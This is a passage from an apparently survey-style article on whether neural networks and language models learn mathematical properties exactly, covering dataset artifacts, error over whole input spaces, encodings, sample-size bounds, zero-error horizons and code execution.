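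Nearly all of this improvement comes from knowing whether the integer is even. A square greater than 1 divides about 59% of even integers but only 19% of odd ones, so answering 0 for even integers and 1 for odd ones is right about half the time. A network that received only the remainders after division by 2 and 3 scored 70.1% on the yes-or-no question. The networks apparently chose between 1 and -1 at random.

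A different encoding would make the yes-or-no question much easier without requiring the network to learn the full rule. Lowry-Duda notes that checking an integer for a few small square factors, such as 4, 9 and 25, gives about 96.7% accuracy.

The choice between 1 and -1 depends on the parity of the number of prime factors, and no known method finds it much faster than factoring the integer. Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, proves that noisy gradient descent cannot learn it efficiently on a fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights. For large enough inputs, the network's squared error almost never falls meaningfully below that of always answering 0. This holds whether the input is given as remainders or as digits in a fixed prime base.

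The proof builds on the symmetry argument that Abbe and Boix-Adserà used for counting ones modulo 4. In base 2, it also relies on the fact that the Möbius function is almost uncorrelated with any parity of an integer's binary digits.

However, the theorem doesn't explain Lowry-Duda's result. It doesn't cover transformers that learn their own representation of each symbol, although Pozdnyakov expects these to fail too. Its bounds are also weak for integers of this size. In base 3, integers up to 10^13 have at most 28 digits, and for 28 digits the proof's bound on the correlations would be about 0.22.

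Sometimes a feature correlates with the answer because of how researchers built the dataset. Chau, Jenne and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning meets Algebraic Combinatorics*, published nine datasets from research mathematics. In one, the task is to predict a whole number, called a *structure constant*, determined by three permutations. To get examples where this number is zero, they took examples where it was nonzero and swapped two entries of one permutation. A swap always changes whether the number of out-of-order pairs in that permutation is odd or even.

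Some of the Python programs that language models wrote for this task scored 100% on the test set by checking only whether the total number of out-of-order pairs was odd. This pattern came from how the examples were sampled, so a perfect score did not show that a program could calculate structure constants. Chau and colleagues have since changed the sampling.

### Error over the whole input space

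Test results can also be misleading when one answer is rare. A *relation* on six elements records whether the first element is related to the second in each ordered pair, so it takes 36 bits. In *A Study of the Learnability of Relational Properties*, Usman, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks, decision trees and other classifiers to recognise 16 properties of relations. One property was being a *partial order*, a consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked.

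One dataset contained 82,359 partial orders and an equal number of random relations that are not partial orders. It left out many partial orders that differ from others only in how their elements are labelled. A neural network trained on 1% of the dataset, about 1,650 examples, correctly classified 99.1% of the rest.

Usman and colleagues used *model counting* to measure error over all possible inputs. A decision tree outputs yes when the input follows certain paths, each of which requires particular bits to be 0 or 1. The condition "the tree outputs yes but the relation is not a partial order" can therefore be written as a logical formula. A model counter calculates or closely estimates how many inputs satisfy this formula, without checking them one by one.

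| Decision tree for partial orders | Test set | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 96.8% |
| Share of yes answers that are right | 99.4% | 0.6% |

"All inputs" again excludes many relabelled copies. These figures imply that the tree accepts about 14 million relations, only about 82,000 of them partial orders. They also imply that partial orders make up about 0.02% of inputs, so always answering no would be more accurate than the tree.

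Precision collapsed mostly because partial orders are rare. On the test set, the tree accepted about 0.6% of the relations that were not partial orders. At that rate, only about 3% of its yes answers over all inputs would have been right. Over all inputs, it actually accepted about 3.3% of the relations that were not partial orders, so only 0.6% of its yes answers were right.

Usman and colleagues applied this method only to decision trees, but the same calculation applies to neural networks. Their best neural network for this property wrongly accepted about 0.07% of the negative test examples. If it accepted the same share of all negative inputs, nearly four in five of its yes answers would be wrong.

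Changing the ratio of negative to positive training examples can help. *Antisymmetry* means that no two different elements are each related to the other. When half of the training examples for this property were positive, 46% of a tree's yes answers were right over all inputs. With 99 negative examples for each positive one, 97% were right. The ordinary test gave at least 97% in both cases, so it did not reveal the difference.

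The decision trees were exact for two properties: whether every element is related to itself, and whether none is. These depend only on the five diagonal entries of a 5 × 5 table. Checking whether a relation is a partial order requires testing every group of three elements, and a decision tree can't reuse one test for all the groups.

A network that does reuse its checks can learn relational properties exactly. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) trained circuits that apply the same small network to every object or pair. The circuits also have built-in operations for testing whether a suitable object exists, counting objects and combining relations. Hara and Watanabe trained them on family trees and graphs with 10 to 40 objects.

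Hara and Watanabe proved the resulting circuit correct in 74 of 100 attempts at ten main tasks, for structures of every finite size that satisfy the task's assumptions. They proved all ten circuits correct for "has a father" and nine of ten for "grandparent", but only two of ten for "maternal great-uncle". A checker with the exact definition decided when to continue training and which circuit to accept, so training used more than ordinary examples.

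Six circuits for the sister relation made no errors on the validation and test data, but the checker proved only one of them correct. Some of the others may also be correct, since the checker often could not decide.

### What the encoding makes easy

The number base determines which digits a network has to combine. The last digit shows whether an integer is even if the base is even, but in an odd base, an integer is even exactly when it has an even number of odd digits. The network therefore has to compute a parity over all the digits. For example, 12 is 110 in base 3, with two odd digits. Charton's base-3 network never learned to recognise common divisors that are even when trained on uniformly random integers.

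The long Collatz step requires a harder version of the same calculation. All of its inputs are odd, but a network needs the remainder when the input is divided by 4 to determine whether the odd rule applies once or more than once. In base 3, that remainder depends on an alternating sum of all the digits. Many networks trained in other odd bases did learn such distinctions, and Charton and Narayanan don't know how.

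They tested whether networks might first convert the integer to a more convenient base. Of 108 networks trained only on conversion, eight reached 98% accuracy, all for closely related bases such as 4 and 8. Nearly all the others scored below 0.2%. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) reports that transformers reached 99.8% accuracy at finding one chosen digit of an integer below 1,000 in a base from 2 to 30. That task is easier because it has a far smaller range and a much shorter answer.

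For simpler calculations, the base affects how much data a network needs but not whether it can succeed. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers to compute a single Collatz step (x/2 for even integers, 3x + 1 for odd ones) on integers up to 200,000. With enough data, the transformers reached full accuracy on held-out integers in every base tested, but some bases required far more data than others.

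| Base | Training integers needed for 90% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 6 | about 410 |
| 12 | about 1,700 |
| 24 | about 2,000 |
| 16 | about 5,500 |
| 8 | about 6,200 |
| 2 | about 7,300 |

The three easiest bases are multiples of 3, so when the network multiplies by 3, the carry from each digit depends only on that digit. In base 6, a digit of 3 becomes 9, 10 or 11 after adding any carry it receives, and it always passes on a carry of 1. In base 8, a digit of 5 becomes 15 and passes on 1, but if it receives a carry of 1, it becomes 16 and passes on 2. A series of digits whose outgoing carry depends on the incoming one can let the last digit affect the first.

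Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted before training that bases with local carries would need less data. When the task changed to 5x + 1, the easy bases were multiples of 5, as this explanation implies. With too few examples in bases 8 and 16, errors were most common on integers that allow long chains of carries.

Encoding matters for permutations too. According to Chau and colleagues, transformers perform poorly at classifying a permutation as odd or even when it is given as a list of numbers. They perform much better when the input gives counts of out-of-order pairs, because most of the calculation is then already done.

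### When accuracy rises with size

In several of the datasets from Chau and colleagues, accuracy rose as the objects grew. The scores below are for layered networks, averaged over three sets of initial weights.

| Task | Size | Accuracy | Always choosing the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of paths across a grid | 10 | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| | 11 | 95.8% | 66.3% |
| | 12 | 98.6% | 66.5% |
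| Valid weaving patterns | 6 | 86.1% | 63.3% |
| | 7 | 99.3% | 85.0% |
| Height of a pattern in a permutation | 8 | 99.4% | 91.4% |
| | 9 | 99.8% | 93.2% |
| | 10 | 99.9% | 94.2% |

The datasets of larger objects also contained many more examples. For the permutation task, the training set grew from about 7,300 examples to 374,000, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of larger objects from the effect of more data. A fairer test would keep the number of examples fixed, or measure how many examples are needed at each object size to reach the same accuracy.

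In another task, networks classify a *quiver*, a kind of directed graph, into one of several families. When Chau and colleagues generated the graphs with more successive alterations, accuracy fell somewhat, even though the datasets grew.

On some tasks, the networks failed at every size tried. The *Robinson-Schensted-Knuth correspondence* turns a permutation into two tables of numbers by inserting its entries one at a time. Networks that had to reverse this process did worse than a predictor that always gave the average answer. The layered network's error was about twice that predictor's error at size 8 and more than four times that predictor's error at size 9.

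A network can still score well while failing completely on rare answers. In another dataset, the task is to predict the coefficients of *Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*, which belong to pairs of permutations. For permutations of size 5, one coefficient is 1 for only 10 of the 14,400 pairs and 0 for the rest. A layered network was 99.9% accurate, but its F1 score, averaged equally over the two answers, was 50%, the same as if it had always answered 0. A transformer got every test example right, though only four of them had the answer 1.

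### Which properties stay accurate

A partial rule can stay as accurate as inputs grow if the common cases stay common. About 61% of random pairs of integers have no common divisor above 1, whether the integers have six digits or sixty. A quarter of odd integers of any length need one application of the odd Collatz rule and one halving. A network that learned the same partial rule for larger integers would therefore score about the same. But longer integers allow more possible divisors and longer runs of steps, so the rule would cover a shrinking share of the possible answers. Charton, and Charton and Narayanan, each used one main range of integers, so this prediction is based on calculation rather than a measured trend.

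For the properties that networks or trees learned exactly, larger inputs add more copies of the same check instead of new kinds of cases. For example, looking for a person's father works the same way among ten people or ten thousand. Exact learning also requires an encoding or architecture that makes each check easy, and training data with enough examples of every outcome.

Parity and the sign of the Möbius function have no common case that a network can learn first, so a network that hasn't learned the rule usually scores close to chance. This makes parity atypical but failure easy to notice. Nonlinearity shares features with both these properties and those that have a common case. A network can't score well on random tables without learning parity, but it can score well while failing on the rare bent and affine functions.

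## How can exactness be tested or guaranteed?

A perfect score on a sample of inputs shows that errors are rare, but ruling them out requires testing every input or proving the network correct, and both are hard to do with a neural network. A language model that can write and run programs offers another option, because it doesn't have to do the calculation itself.

### What a sample can show

If a network makes no errors on a million random inputs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate over all inputs is below about 3 in a million. A network with error rate ε has a (1 - ε)^1,000,000 chance of making no errors in such a test, which is about 5% when ε is 3 in a million. For n tests, the limit is about 3/n.

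On 64-bit inputs, such as the truth tables of six-variable functions, an error rate of at most 3 in a million still allows about 5.5 × 10^13 wrong answers. Lowering that limit to one wrong answer would take about 5.5 × 10^19 random tests, three times as many as testing every possible input once.

The limit also holds only for the distribution that the tests were drawn from. Error on a balanced test set can differ greatly from error over the whole input space, as it did with the decision trees for partial orders.

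### Turning high accuracy into exact answers

For parity, high accuracy on random strings is enough to get exact answers. To find the parity of any string x, one can choose a random string r of the same length and add the two bit by bit modulo 2. The parity of x is the parity of x + r plus the parity of r, modulo 2. For example, if x is 1011 and r is 0110, then x + r is 1101. The parities of 1101 and 0110 are 1 and 0, which add up to 1, the parity of 1011.

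Suppose a network computes parity correctly on 99% of 64-bit strings. To find the parity of any string x, we can choose a uniformly random string r and add the network's answers for r and x + r, with all addition modulo 2. Both r and x + r are uniformly random, however unusual x is, so the result is right at least 98% of the time. We can repeat this with 41 random choices of r and take the majority answer. Even if we use the same 41 strings for every input, the chance that the vote is wrong on at least one of the 2^64 possible inputs is below 0.1%. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld introduced this kind of correction along with their test for linearity.

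A weaker version would work for nonlinearity. Equivalent functions, as defined earlier, have the same nonlinearity, so we could give a network many randomly chosen equivalent versions of a table and take its most common answer. This vote is reliable if the network is right on more than half of the table's equivalence class.

High overall accuracy doesn't guarantee high accuracy on small classes, such as the 64 affine functions of five variables. Researchers could measure accuracy on each class separately. Testing a thousand truth tables from each of the 150,357 classes of six-variable functions would take about 150 million predictions.

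Both methods rely on a fact about the rule that the network may not have learned. Someone who knows that fact could usually write a program for the rule instead of training a network.

### Rules that random examples can't tell apart

Learning from random examples has the same limitation as testing on them. György and colleagues prove that if two candidate rules disagree on a share p of inputs, no learning method can reliably identify the correct one from fewer than 1/(2p) random examples. With so few examples, there is at least a 50% chance that the rules agree on all of them. The data are then the same whichever rule is correct, so any choice is wrong for one of the two. The method must therefore fail at least a quarter of the time for at least one of the rules.

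The main example splits a string of d bits into two halves and reads each half as a binary number. One rule outputs 1 if the left number is at least as large as the right, and the other only if it is strictly larger. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, as in 1010, which happens for one string in 2^(d/2). For 64 bits, that is one in 4.3 billion, so a learner needs at least 2.1 billion random examples.

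Both rules are simple enough for a single neuron to compute, and both answers are common. Uniformly random strings cover the whole input space evenly, so the training distribution has none of the gaps that are often used to explain errors on unfamiliar inputs.

Parity is different because any two different parity functions disagree on half of all strings. The lower bound on the number of examples is therefore only one, and the obstacle for gradient descent is computation rather than a lack of information.

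This assumes that the learner considers only parities. A network can also represent a function that matches parity on every 64-bit string except one, and random examples would almost never reveal the difference. Learning parity exactly therefore requires a training method that avoids such functions. Abbe and colleagues proved that training avoids them in one case, a wide network with initial weights of 1 and -1.

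The bound so far applies to a learner that must be able to find either rule. György and colleagues use symmetry to extend it to a single fixed rule. Training a fully connected network usually treats all input positions alike, and it treats the two answers alike if the last layer's initial weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. Swapping the two numbers and reversing every answer turns "at least as large" into "strictly larger". Training therefore favors neither rule, and it needs about 2^(d/2) random examples even if "at least as large" is the only rule the network has to learn.

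The symmetry argument gives no useful bound for full parity. Reordering the bits leaves full parity unchanged, and reversing the answers changes the output on every string, so a single example would be enough to detect the reversal.

### Choosing examples instead of sampling them

One example with two equal numbers is enough to show which of the two comparison rules is right. György and colleagues therefore suggest choosing training examples deliberately. They prove that for any rule a single neuron can compute on d input bits, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples leads a *maximum-margin classifier* to exactly that rule. This classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. For 64 bits, the bound is 130 well-chosen examples, which can replace billions of random ones.

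Gradient descent with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, also approaches the maximum-margin solution, but slowly. In simulations by György and colleagues, it took a very long time to learn the exact comparison rule, even from a good set of examples. They also expect such a small set to work poorly for a network with several layers, because the examples have to suit the learner as well as the rule.

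Further training can destroy an exact solution. György and colleagues cite a 2023 demonstration by Van den Broeck, in which a transformer started with parameters that solved a logic problem exactly but became inexact after training on instances of the same problem. Cross-entropy also falls as the model becomes more confident in correct answers, so the parameters that minimise it on a sample may not give the right answer on every input.

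Their other proposals include building known symmetries into the network, searching for inputs on which it fails, and training it on intermediate steps. They tried the last on small logic puzzles, where a transformer had to decide whether a statement followed from some facts and if-then rules. After training with intermediate steps, its accuracy was 100% on new puzzles from the same random generator and 99.9% on puzzles from a different one. This was much better than without the steps, but still not exact.

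In Angluin's original theory of exact learning, published in 1988, the learner gets more help. It can submit its current rule to be checked, and it receives a counterexample if the rule is wrong. The checker that Hara and Watanabe used to train circuits on family relations played a similar role.

### Objections to making exactness the goal

György and colleagues argue that AI systems that reason should aim for exactness. One objection they discuss is that ordinary training may remove nearly all noticeable mistakes without this aim. They reply that even very rare mistakes are unacceptable if one of them could be catastrophic. This is a good argument for exactness where a single error could do great harm, but it doesn't show that exactness is worth the effort elsewhere.

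Another objection to exactness as a goal is that nobody could confirm that a network had achieved it. Checking by brute force that a network correctly compares every pair of 32-bit numbers would take 2^64 tests. György and colleagues answer that the goal is still useful for designing training methods, and that better verification methods may be developed. Verification is sometimes easy already, as with the single linear layer that learned the Walsh spectrum.

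A third objection is that learning should only guide a conventional program that guarantees correctness. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, works this way once a problem is in formal language. If its learned part performs badly, the search takes longer, but a wrong proof doesn't pass. György and colleagues reply that most problems arrive in ordinary language, so a learned translator must first translate them, and it can make mistakes. They cite a system whose translations were correct for 76% of problems like those it was trained on and 46% of others.

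Their reply is weaker for combinatorial properties, because a bit string or a truth table is already in formal language and needs no translation.

### Training that is provably exact

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025), in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*, prove that training can produce exact binary arithmetic. Their networks learn a small step that produces the sum of two numbers when repeated, rather than learning to give the sum in one pass.

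To add 011 and 001 (3 and 1), for example, we first add the bits in each position without carrying, which gives 010, and write the carries separately, which also gives 010. Adding these two strings in the same way gives 000 with carries of 100. One more round gives 100 with nothing to carry, which is 4. Each position has only a few cases, and each training example describes one of them. For two 10-bit numbers, 40 examples cover every case, although there are 1,048,576 pairs of numbers.

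The proof works as follows:

1. An encoding that the designer supplies gives each of the 40 cases its own direction, at right angles to all the others. The input to the network is a combination of the directions for the cases that currently apply.
2. For an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, a formula gives the average output after training, taken over random initial weights. Each output bit is a weighted sum of the training answers. Cases that apply have a positive weight, and the others have a smaller negative one.
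3. If an output bit should be 0, none of the cases that apply has a 1 there, so the sum is zero or negative. If the bit should be 1, exactly one case that applies has a 1 there, and at most one other case counts against it. For addition, the positive weight is at least four times as large as the negative one, so the sum is positive.
4. A single network differs randomly from the average, so many networks are trained separately, and the sign of their average output decides each bit.

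With enough networks, there is a high probability that the result is right for every pair of numbers at every step. Rounding after each step keeps small errors from building up. The number of networks required grows with the square of the numbers' bit length, so 20-bit addition needs about four times as many as 10-bit addition.

The same approach works for multiplication, reordering bits, and "subtract and branch if negative", an instruction from which a programmer can build any program.

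Back de Luca and colleagues don't need billions of random examples because their training set contains every case the networks will handle. But to prepare such a set, someone must already know the algorithm. The examples even spell out the parity of two bits, which is the same as adding them without carrying. The theorem therefore guarantees that the networks carry out known instructions exactly, but not that they discover those instructions.

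The guarantee also holds only for infinitely wide networks. Back de Luca and colleagues trained real networks, with 50,000 hidden neurons, only on reordering bits. Longer numbers change the input size, so they require new networks.

### Testing every input up to a given size

For small inputs, researchers can skip the theory and test everything. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, uses this to measure the *zero-error horizon* of language models. The horizon is the largest size up to which a model answers every instance correctly, with a fixed prompt and with the most likely output chosen at each step. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to answer directly, without tools, Sato found these horizons:

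| Task | Measure of size | Horizon | A failure at the next size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Number of bits | 4 | Answered 1 for 11000 |
| Multiplication | Larger of the two numbers | 126 | Answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414 |
| Balanced brackets | Number of brackets | 10 | Called a string of 11 brackets balanced |
| Fewest colours for a graph | Number of points | 4 | Answered 3 for a graph that needs 2 |

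The bracket error is striking because an odd number of brackets can never balance.

The horizons for different tasks are not comparable, because there are 30 bit strings of length 1 to 4 but 15,876 products of two numbers from 1 to 126. A horizon also doesn't measure accuracy beyond it, so GPT-5.2 could have been wrong on one five-bit string or on most of them.

Models with the same accuracy can have different horizons. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, both scored 98.6% on all products of numbers from 1 to 99, but their horizons were 33 and 42. If their errors had been scattered at random, a typical horizon would have been about 7, so both models made their errors mostly on larger numbers.

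The gap between 33 and 42 is less meaningful than it looks, though. With a differently worded prompt, the smaller model reached 46 and the larger one 40. Across five prompts, the horizon of a 14-billion-parameter version ranged from 26 to 43. Because a single mistake can lower the horizon drastically, the measure is useful as a warning but unreliable for ranking models. Sato recommends using the lowest horizon from several prompts where safety matters.

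Errors do not always become more common as inputs grow. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026), in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, asked language models to count the items in lists of 3 to 15. In one comparison, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 counted every ten-item list correctly but only 5% of eleven-item lists. It tended to replace odd counts with nearby even ones.

When a model gave the wrong count, a linear formula applied to its internal numbers still recovered the correct count 85% to 96% of the time. Failure on a small input therefore doesn't prove that a model can't do the calculation, because the error may come from the last stage of producing the answer.

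Exhaustive testing soon becomes impractical as inputs grow. Testing parity on all strings of up to 20 bits requires checking about two million answers, and each further bit doubles the total. Sato made the tests up to about ten times faster by sharing computation between similar prompts, but for parity a tenfold speed-up allows only three more bits. It helps more with multiplication, where it roughly triples the range of numbers that can be tested.

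Most studies therefore switch to sampling. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested small language models on all 8,991 products of up to two digits by two digits, and on random samples of larger ones. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit's parity (odd or even) was still correct in 92.7% of cases, compared with about 44% by chance. Similar models from Meta and Google did not show this pattern. An error pattern like this can suggest how a model calculates, which its accuracy and horizon do not reveal.

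### Longer reasoning

Nobody appears to have published zero-error horizons for models newer than GPT-5.2. In other tests, letting a model reason before it answers greatly improved accuracy but did not make it exact. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5's accuracy rose from 14.2% with minimal reasoning to 97.8% with maximal reasoning on multiplication, and from 76.6% to 98.4% on addition. Sato also found that GPT-5.2 often misjudged a short string of brackets even in its reasoning mode.

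Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, tested five older reasoning models, the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, on parity, bracket matching, adding lists of numbers and finding an item in a list. As problem size increased from 2 to 500, the chance of a right answer fell roughly exponentially.

On addition, the scale of the decline was about 26 numbers for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, which has 70 billion parameters. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the scale by about 1.6. Larger models therefore stay accurate on longer lists, but because the decline is exponential, no list is short enough to guarantee a correct sum. If the largest model's accuracy started at 100% and fell toward zero on this scale, it would already get about 3% of ten-number sums wrong.

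Making individual steps more reliable can keep even very long calculations free of errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves disks between pegs, in more than a million steps without a mistake. The system split the task into minimal steps and took a vote on each one. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports that a small model computed an MD5 digest, a digital fingerprint of a file, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. When voting was used to make the arithmetic reliable, the model could do every operation itself, without the tools.

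Voting is so effective because of how errors build up over steps, as calculated earlier. But each of these successes is a perfect run, which doesn't prove that the method is exact. If the million steps were a random sample of similar steps, we could estimate the error rate per step to be below about 3 in a million.

### Letting the model write a program

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) reports a test in which running code helped a model much more than reasoning alone. The model has to reconstruct a Boolean function that is a sum modulo 2 of products of bits. Given the products found so far and 32 labelled inputs, it must find the next product.

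To do this, the model first has to remove the effect of the known products from each label by computing the parity of the number of known products that equal 1. About half of the 127 known products are switched off on any given input, so the model has to evaluate around 2,000 products over the 32 inputs. Any mistake can make a label misleading.

Koplow and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both with high reasoning effort.

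| Known products | Sol, no tools | Sol, running code | Opus, no tools | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Guessing would succeed once in 220 attempts, so without code both models were close to chance at the largest size. Server errors prevented four of Sol's attempts at that size. Even a perfect score on 50 attempts is compatible with an error rate of almost 6%.

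The improvement came from running the code, not from thinking in terms of a program. In another experiment with two smaller Qwen3 models, Koplow and colleagues left a successful program and its output in the conversation but didn't let the models run any more code. Accuracy on the next step was 0.4% or lower, even though the models could revise their answers.

If a model writes a program to compute a property, the program can be verified instead of the network. For example, a parity program can start at 0 and flip its value at every 1. It is right for the empty string, and if it is right after any number of bits, it is right after one more, so it is right for strings of every length, provided that the computer runs it correctly. No such short argument is available for a network with thousands or billions of trained parameters. Similarly, a model asked for the nonlinearity of a six-variable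 function could write the fast Walsh transform, and the answer would not depend on whether a network can learn nonlinearity from examples.

Sato notes that a model with a calculator may have an unlimited horizon for multiplication, but might not if it multiplies small numbers itself and gets them wrong, or misuses the calculator's result. It could also copy a long bit string incorrectly into its program. Even if the program is exact, the model and program together may not be, and researchers can usually assess the combination only by sampling. Once someone has checked the program, however, they can run it without the model.

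For harder problems, the program a model writes is often wrong. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2026) compares solving algorithmic problems in words with writing and running code. GPT-5.4 solved 43% of problems in words and 54% with code, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 53% in words and 78% with code, although the sets of problems scored were not identical. In each of four other models, between 56% and 82% of the failures with code came from programs that finished normally but gave a wrong answer, far more than came from programs that crashed.

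A second model could check the program by reading it, but that is not reliable either. *CodeWalk* (2026) tested whether models could tell if two programs always give the same output. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 98.8% of the time on single pieces of code and 72.3% when the programs combined ten pieces. On the ten-piece programs, it still recognised nearly every pair that differed, but it accepted only about half of the equivalent pairs. A checker with this bias would rarely approve a wrong program, but it would reject many correct ones, and its approval would not be a proof.
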